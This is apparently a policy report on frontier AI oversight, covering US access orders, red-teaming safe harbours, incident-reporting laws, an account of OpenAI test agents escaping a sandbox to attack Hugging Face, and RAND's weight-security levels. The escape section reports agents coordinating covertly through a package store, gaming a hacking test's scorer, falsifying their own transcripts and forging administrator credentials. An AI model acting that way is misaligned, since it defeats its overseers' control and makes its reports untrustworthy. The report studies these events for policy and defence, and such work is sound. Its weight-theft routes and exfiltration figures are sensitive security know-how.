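On 12 June, ten days after the order and before its testing process could have started, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees (RANE (2026)). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the department's order unprecedented.

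The action reportedly came after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak affecting Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order a possible "misunderstanding" about security flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process for doing so (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in Willison (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

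OpenAI came under pressure next. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026). The government cleared a broad release on 8 July.

### Voluntary framework or licence

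The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Under a clause in the June order, nothing in that part of it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House denied that it was overseeing all new models, which it said would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order when Trump signed it.

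The clause only stops officials from using that part of the order as the legal basis for a licence. Another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer, so the framework is voluntary in name only. He accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he wants Congress to set the rules, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. He fears that a president could use a secret process to reward friends and punish opponents.

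Among other critics, Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the design is workable but should have been mandatory. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute liked the voluntary approach but called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent". In the September letter that ARI published, groups ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity accept that parts of the framework may need to stay secret, but warn that sharing the rest only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

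Licensing ordinarily means that the law forbids release until an official approves it, and no US law does that for AI models. But OpenAI waited 12 days for approval of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best models off the market. The company is unlikely to have felt free to refuse, so "licensing" is a reasonable description of what happened in June and July. It is much less certain that the term fits the framework finished in August, because two improvised interventions are poor evidence about a document that came after them.

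In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The British test in November partly answers this, since OpenAI gave the UK institute a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The remaining uncertainty discourages outside testing in general, because if one reported jailbreak can get a product withdrawn, developers have a reason to restrict who looks for jailbreaks unless they know what officials will do with the findings.

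### Testing without an invitation

Independent researchers can test any public model, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued. Developers' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and automated systems may close the accounts of researchers whose tests look like criminal use. In the United States, a company could also try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under this law, but that policy does not bind private companies. Because it concerns security flaws, a researcher who gets a model to give racist advice or weapons instructions also can't be sure that it applies.

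The June order told the Attorney General to prioritise cases under the same law against people who use AI to break into computers. The order is aimed at criminals but contains no exception for researchers.

As a remedy, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith testing. Researchers would have to follow published rules, such as reporting flaws privately first and not touching other people's data. The promise not to close accounts may matter more from day to day, because lawsuits are rare, while losing an account ends a project immediately. Universities or another independent body could vet researchers in advance, so that the company does not just choose those likely to be friendly.

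A would-be attacker can also claim to be a researcher. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring registration and limiting the most dangerous biological and chemical tests to vetted people. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection only for testers who comply with established best practices, and warn against creating a liability gap, in which nobody is responsible for harm caused by a careless test. A safe harbour would mostly let more people test what the public already uses, and publish what they find without first asking the company. Even a generous one would not give researchers access to unreleased models, reasoning traces or versions without safeguards.

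## Sharing risk information and reporting incidents

Developers can share information about dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and incidents with each other and with governments, and governments can share it with developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and usually voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, generally because a law requires it.

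| Route | What people pass on | Main channels | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between developers | Jailbreaks, attack patterns, dangerous test results | Frontier Model Forum; direct contact between security teams | Competition law, trade secrets, danger of the information itself |
| Developers to government | Test results, incidents, risks from internal use | Testing agreements, briefings, legally required reports | Liability, trade secrets, fear of how officials will react |
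| Government to developers | Intelligence on attackers, flaws found in official tests | Government testing institutes, briefings, official warnings | Classified information, confidentiality rules |

Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing risk information because rivals who discuss unreleased products, or agree to delay them, can look like a cartel. Sharing can also expose trade secrets, since rivals who are warned that a model has learned to do something dangerous learn that it is possible, and perhaps how. A message admitting a flaw could later become evidence in a lawsuit. Some findings, such as a working jailbreak for biological questions, are themselves dangerous, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

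### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025 all of the Forum's member companies signed an agreement designed to get around these obstacles. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits it to three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and the people behind them;
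- "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons, offensive hacking or the ability to act autonomously.

The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its filters, designing tests or preparing for incidents. For example, it may create training data to close a known safety gap, but not to make its product more capable generally. These limits help with competition law and give the sender some assurance that a rival won't exploit a warning commercially. However, the sender would find it hard to check compliance, since a researcher who reads about another company's dangerous result can't forget it when planning the next model.

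The Frontier Model Forum reports in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which either a scientist or an attacker might send. It says the sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it has not published how many warnings they sent, how quickly they sent them, or what any firm changed. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that were distilling their models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in the blog post *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*. The three companies had a shared commercial interest in cooperating, so this is weak evidence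 that they would be as open about an embarrassing failure of their own.

The agreement covers only Forum members, so it currently excludes xAI, the Chinese developers, and the companies that an escaped model might attack. The Forum plans a trial with other frontier developers and is exploring information exchanges with governments.

### Between governments and developers

Developers can brief officials informally about a new capability or an early test result. The Forum supports such briefings but warns that companies will say less if taking part triggers a legal duty to report. Companies had another reason for caution after June 2026, when an order took two Anthropic models off the market, reportedly following a warning about a jailbreak.

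Governments can also tell developers things that no company could learn alone. The UK's AI Security Institute gives them the results of its tests, and US officials have warned them about distillation by foreign competitors. But intelligence on a hostile state's hackers is often classified, and a company can act on it only if some of its staff have security clearance.

Even unclassified incident reports can go no further than the agency that receives them. SB 53 lets California officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Illinois has a similar list, and neither includes other developers. Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that governments should be able to warn vulnerable companies and the public, and should share selected reports with close allies. The EU's AI Act already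 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that sign a confidentiality agreement.

### Project Glasswing

A developer can also share a dangerous capability with the people who have to defend against it. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, restricted the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards, giving those organisations a head start of about two months.

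The value of that head start depends on what the model is good at. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, although a working exploit helps them decide which to fix first. The evidence for keeping the model from attackers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it greatly benefits the chosen defenders.

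Selective access also leaves out organisations the developer did not choose, including small ones that may be slowest to repair their systems. It makes sense to start with the makers of widely used software, because everyone who installs their updates benefits from the fixes. The executive order of June 2026 later provided for a similar arrangement, with the government helping to choose the "trusted partners".

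### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident", which all three define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. It means any of the following:

- **Weights:** unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
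- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, if a foreign state stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt or another clause applied. By then, officials would have lost their best chance to act on the information.

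| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

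The urgent notice goes to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police. For an ordinary report, the Illinois General Assembly requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The developer may amend the report later, so it does not need to finish its investigation within 72 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Illinois officials need only consider reading those reports, while they must review the ones from developers.

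The public sees almost none of this information. Incident reports in California are exempt from public records requests, and even the copies sent to lawmakers and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). Illinois exempts the reports too. Both states will publish regular summaries with the companies' names removed. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and Illinois's is due two years later. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, and it keeps criminals from learning attack methods that work. But a yearly anonymous summary comes too late, and is probably too vague, to help another developer with the same weakness.

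### Serious incidents under the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice covers more events, and its deadlines depend on the harm. After learning that its model may have been involved, a signatory has:

- 2 days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying out its own;
- 10 days for a death;
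- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The first report goes to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These follow-up reports matter as much as the first, because a company seldom knows the cause of an incident in the first few days. Unlike US state laws, the Code requires a report when someone steals a model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

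### Protection for staff who report

Employees may be the only people who know about an incident that their company has missed or decided not to report. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. In Illinois, employees can make protected disclosures to the state agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or other AI companies.

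Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The Illinois act requires the company to send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and quarterly updates to its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These rules make it harder for a company to set up a channel that nobody reads.

A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify, though general whistleblower laws may still help. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation, and that the danger an employee reports must meet the threshold for a catastrophic risk. An employee would often have to judge how large a disaster could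 be before knowing whether the law protects them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The models were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each AI agent attacks a piece of software to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

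Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. OpenAI let the agents install software through Artifactory, a package store it ran itself. Agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another there and use flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
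|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note asking others for a missing file | – |
| 26 May | They reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator credentials for Artifactory | An alert led responders to the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
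| 4–7 July | Their activity crashed Artifactory | Responders found the compromise, rebuilt the service and reported a flaw to its maker, JFrog; testing resumed |
| 8–10 July | They got back online, built a new message board and shared 14 Hugging Face credentials | – |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July |
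| 19 July | They took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials for its databases and messaging platform, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

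Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents in the attack divided up the work, shared stolen credentials and asked one another to wait before risky steps. One agent directed much of this work and issued about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

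The agents' main aim was apparently to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved. Agents had quickly worked out how to generate the flags without hacking anything, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had found the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

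That mistaken belief led agents to study ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. Some replaced the command they had run with a different one in the record, and METR found at least one such fake in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. The fakes it saw were all small, but nobody had told the agents to falsify their transcripts, and developers rely on transcripts to find out what their models did.

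METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its analysis. The researchers had too much material to read by hand, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July and left out the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The findings are therefore good evidence of how the agents under investigation behaved, but little evidence of how well the company responded. METR also acknowledges that it knew while writing that a harsh report could discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations, in which outsiders could rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data.

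### Late recognition

OpenAI staff had seen the main warning signs weeks before the attack. One team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, and security responders came across the board again on 27 June. But the leaders who handled the Artifactory crash on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. They fixed the security flaw they had found and let the tests restart. Two days after the restart, agents had full control of one sandbox's host machine, and within a week they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

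OpenAI did not stop the tests until almost eight weeks after the late-May sighting, partly because people treated the crash as a software security fault, when it was also evidence about what the models were trying to do. OpenAI plans to define who can pause a test and to set severity levels that trigger escalation for behaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents.

Speed mattered on the last day too. The new alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm.

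Each company also had only part of the evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later the two companies compared details and found the same stolen credentials and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in both investigations. A fuller exchange on 17 July might have revealed the connection before the agents took over the OpenAI cluster.

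### Testing the incident against the definition

Only California's law was in force in July. Under its definition of a critical safety incident, the result is as follows.

| Clause | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody died or suffered bodily injury | No |
| Catastrophe | Damage was far below the thresholds | No |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
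| Deception | Agents falsified records and evaded restrictions | Arguable |

The attack closely resembled a catastrophic risk as the states define it, except that it did less harm than their definitions require. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

The deception clause applies only if the incident meets all of its conditions. When Arnold and Llerena applied it in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's findings in August largely resolved that question. Even if the agents meant to deceive only an automatic scorer and not OpenAI's staff, the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and false transcripts would mislead anyone who read them. The agents also forged administrator credentials to get past OpenAI's controls.

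Sources disagree about whether this happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking on set tasks, not attacks on an uninvolved company. Their reading fits the wording better, and under the other reading a developer could avoid reporting almost any escape by pointing out that some test was under way.

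The hardest condition to satisfy is that the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured. But the clause concerns risk, so low actual harm does not prove that the condition is unmet. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that such autonomous attacks represent a critical shift in security. Together with METR's evidence, this makes the case for reporting under this clause reasonable, though far from certain.

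But a deputy director of California's emergency office testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR and OpenAI published their reports 16 days later. An agency that has to decide whether an event is reportable before it has the facts is likely to miss events like this one, and a company making the same decision about itself has a reason to read the clause narrowly.

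If the clause did apply and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report was due in California by 4 August. Had New York's and Illinois's laws been in force, their 72-hour limits would have required a report by about 23 July. Illinois's deadline runs from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a regulator there could also ask whether OpenAI had known enough on 5 July.

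The EU Code would probably have covered at least part of the incident. It treats serious cyberattacks as reportable even if no one is injured, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product. Whether the Code would have covered the internal model is less clear, because the AI Act excludes research models.

### Who learned of it, and how

OpenAI voluntarily reported flaws to JFrog, contacted Hugging Face and the owners of other affected services, and published a first account within a day of making the connection. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which. If OpenAI sent California a report anyway, outsiders would not know, because such reports are confidential.

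One company's disclosure may have encouraged others. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But companies don't voluntarily disclose every incident. Mission Local cites a later Reuters report linking OpenAI agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which the company had not made public.

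A warning in late May, when OpenAI first saw agents passing notes through a shared package store, could have helped other developers. Many companies train agents in similar environments and could have checked their own package stores for messages. The observation appears to fit the Forum's category of "capabilities of concern", so the Forum's agreement would have allowed OpenAI to tell the other members. There is no public record of such a warning. A report to California would not have reached the other members, and Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum.

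Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring reports of serious events, such as weight theft or loss of control, even when nobody has been harmed, and giving regulators the power to demand details afterwards. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Fortune (2026).

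The Frontier Model Forum is more wary of broad definitions, arguing that they could overwhelm officials with trivial reports and that voluntary sharing suits near misses better. Its members are the companies that would have to report, but the concern has some basis because a single developer runs a great many tests. The concern is less persuasive when a report needs only a date and a few sentences. California's lawsuit over the incident alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, as Smalley reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). A state agency could read 80 such notices in a day.

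## Protecting model weights from theft

A developer cannot recall stolen model weights, and reporting the theft does little to undo it, so protection has to be in place beforehand. How much protection a developer needs depends on who is likely to attack. Specialists usually discuss this using a scale that RAND published in 2024. It runs from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND offered the scale as a guide for security teams, not as a standard for certifying companies, but former officials and journalists now use it to grade companies.

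### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the others were government and industry security specialists, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The researchers used the interviews and published evidence to list 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They included a method if they found a successful real-world case, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

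| Kind of attack | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | Using a weakness hidden on purpose in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Imitating the model by training on its answers |
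| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving a rigged USB device in an office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Planting code in software that the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

The experts rated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with ordinary protection. They considered eight routes out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for leading state hackers. A company that plans only for criminals may overlook these routes. RAND assigned each defence to a level according to which attackers could use the route it blocks.

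The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but much less about states. Many with national security backgrounds said the most advanced state operations they knew of had almost never become public. RAND warns that its ratings may therefore be too low.

The ratings are also more than two years old. A criminal group with an unrestricted version of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat the UK institute's hardest test network, might be able to carry out attacks that only states could in 2024. If so, a company that meets RAND's description of SL3 may no longer be safe from all the attackers SL3 was meant to stop.

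### The five security levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Access logs, multifactor authentication, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers only, tracking of copies, hardware security keys, outside security tests |
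| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central stores, interfaces that prevent copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no network connection, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

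SL4 and SL5 differ in how much a state cares about the target. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4 operations a year but reserve SL5 operations for a handful of targets. An independent layer of security is one that should hold even if every other layer has failed. RAND wants so many of these layers at the top of the scale because a state may have a stock of flaws that nobody else knows about.

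Strength in one area of security does not make up for a gap in another. Excellent software security, for example, does not stop a cleaner from walking out with a disk. SL2 deliberately excludes insider threats, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

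### The main controls

Every extra copy of the weights is another target. Training, research and the public product may each need a copy, and a researcher may want to put a checkpoint on a convenient server. At SL2, the company keeps weights off laptops and either blocks stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, staff cannot make a copy on their own initiative. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve setting up a copy in a new data centre.

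The next step is to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Its experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

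Better interfaces make this dispute less important, because people can then use the weights without being able to copy them. RAND describes three kinds:

- The company offers only a few reviewed functions, such as sending in text and receiving the model's answer.
- Researchers run any code they like on a secure server, but the server limits how much data can come out.
- Researchers work freely on an isolated computer, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic storage.

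Reviewers have to consider what a function allows when it is used repeatedly, because an attacker can run code that returns a single weight until it has returned the whole model. Popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives full access to the weights, so it doesn't meet the requirements of any of the three designs. SL3 therefore hinders safety research as well as product development.

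Two-person approval protects the code around the weights. Without it, one dishonest employee, or an attacker who has hacked one employee's computer, could quietly change an interface so that it leaks the weights. An attacker who controls two employees' computers could still propose a change on one and approve it on the other overnight, so SL4 also requires a wait of at least 24 hours, during which other staff can notice the change and block it.

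Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a sealed part of the hardware, which holds the key and runs only code that the company has audited and signed. That code can return the model's answer but not the weights or the key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next big improvement, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024 and did not protect AI chips from someone with physical access to them.

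An insider-threat programme begins with background checks for all employees and, at SL3, extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or other sensitive systems. Colleagues are an important source of warnings. A US Defense Department report cited by RAND found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. SL4 adds closer monitoring of people with direct access, occasional integrity tests and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. AI companies have started to hire people with intelligence experience, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

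Physical security at SL3 requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines, frequent patrols for intruders and regular searches for unauthorised devices. At SL4, neither one person nor two people together can get to the weights without further approval, and phones and laptops are not allowed near the protected machines.

Supply-chain security requires a company to treat everything it buys as a possible threat, including the air conditioning. The requirements become very demanding at SL4, where only approved applications may run on devices with access to the weights. RAND thinks that popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review because it depends on so much other code. A company would have to spend heavily on securing that software or write its own.

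Finally, the company pays outsiders to try to steal the weights. At SL3, RAND recommends giving an elite team substantial funding, the system's source code and an employee's credentials, so that it can test what an insider could do.

### How long a theft takes

The size of a frontier model makes it easier to protect. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits. At 10 gigabits per second, sending that much data out of a data centre takes

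8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

At one megabit per second it takes

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 93 days.

A security team could easily spend 13 minutes working out whether the first alert was real. Over 93 days, it would have many chances to notice the traffic and stop it. Even if the theft succeeded, the developer might already have replaced the stolen model.

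However, the thief may not need the full terabyte. Models that store each weight in 16 bits often work reasonably well when it is cut to 4, which reduces the file to 250 gigabytes. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file.

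| Limit on outgoing data | Full terabyte | 4-bit copy (250 GB) | One tenth (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 9 days |
| 5% of the weights per year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights per year | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |

The last two rows give RAND's suggested limits of 1% for the secure research server at SL3 and 5% for all continuous connections out of the protected machines at SL4. At SL4 the hardware must enforce the limit, for example through low-bandwidth cables, because an attacker who takes over the system could switch off a limit set in software.

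RAND's own examples show how easily individual quotas can add up to a limit that is too loose. It suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 such accounts. A single account would need more than 80 years to send out a terabyte of weights, but an attacker who controlled all 50 would need only 20 months, or five months for a 4-bit copy. In a year, the 50 accounts could send out 60% of the weights, although the same recommendation gives 1% as its example of a safe total.

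A tight output limit is also hard to combine with selling access to a model. A limit of five per cent of a terabyte a year allows 50 gigabytes of output. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 400 tokens per second, enough to serve eight customers at a time at 50 tokens per second each. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. Both views can be right for different machines, since a server that stores old checkpoints needs to send out little data, while one that runs a public product needs to send out a great deal.

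An outbound limit does nothing against several other attacks:

- A thief carries out a disk, or gets an executive to approve a copy.
- The attacker finds another copy, such as a backup, on a system without the limit.
- The attacker wants something small. A 50-kilobyte description of a training method takes 0.4 seconds to send at one megabit per second.
- A competitor trains its own model on answers that it buys like any other customer.
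- A saboteur alters the weights where they are, so nothing has to leave.

### Choosing a level

RAND's scale matches levels of protection to the attackers they would stop, but developers still have to decide how much protection a model needs. They do this in their frontier AI frameworks by linking security to capability thresholds. They consider what harm a model could do and who would want to use it that way. A model that helps novices make a known biological weapon would attract terrorists and criminals, which points to SL3. A state might mount a major operation to steal a model that can do AI research by itself, which points to SL4 or SL5. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended protection around SL2 for several kinds of misuse, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it.

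A company that waits for a test score before strengthening its security may leave a dangerous model poorly protected for months. It therefore has to predict what the model will be able to do and prepare in advance. Preparing for the higher security levels can take longer than training the model.

Official commitments and laws leave most of this choice to the developer. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to restrict unreleased weights to people whose jobs require access and to set up a programme to detect insider threats. The state laws require large frontier developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. A developer with weak security could apparently comply by describing it accurately.

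The EU Code of Practice is more specific, requiring signatories to set a security goal that identifies the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing, and to adopt measures that meet it. But none of the Code, the state laws or the 2023 commitments sets a RAND level or expressly requires protection from a determined nation-state.

### The SL5 standard

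Some of the measures in RAND's description of SL5 had yet to be developed. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

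The draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research. Such a lab would earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, so it could afford to cut those models off from the internet. Training, research and internal deployment would all run on a network with no outside connections.

Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Only tested and signed code could run there, and nobody could write and run code interactively. A physical bandwidth limit would stop the weights from leaving even if other defences failed. Staff would use encrypted disks for any transfer too large for the limit. Researchers could experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network. AI models that write and run their own experiments would also work outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

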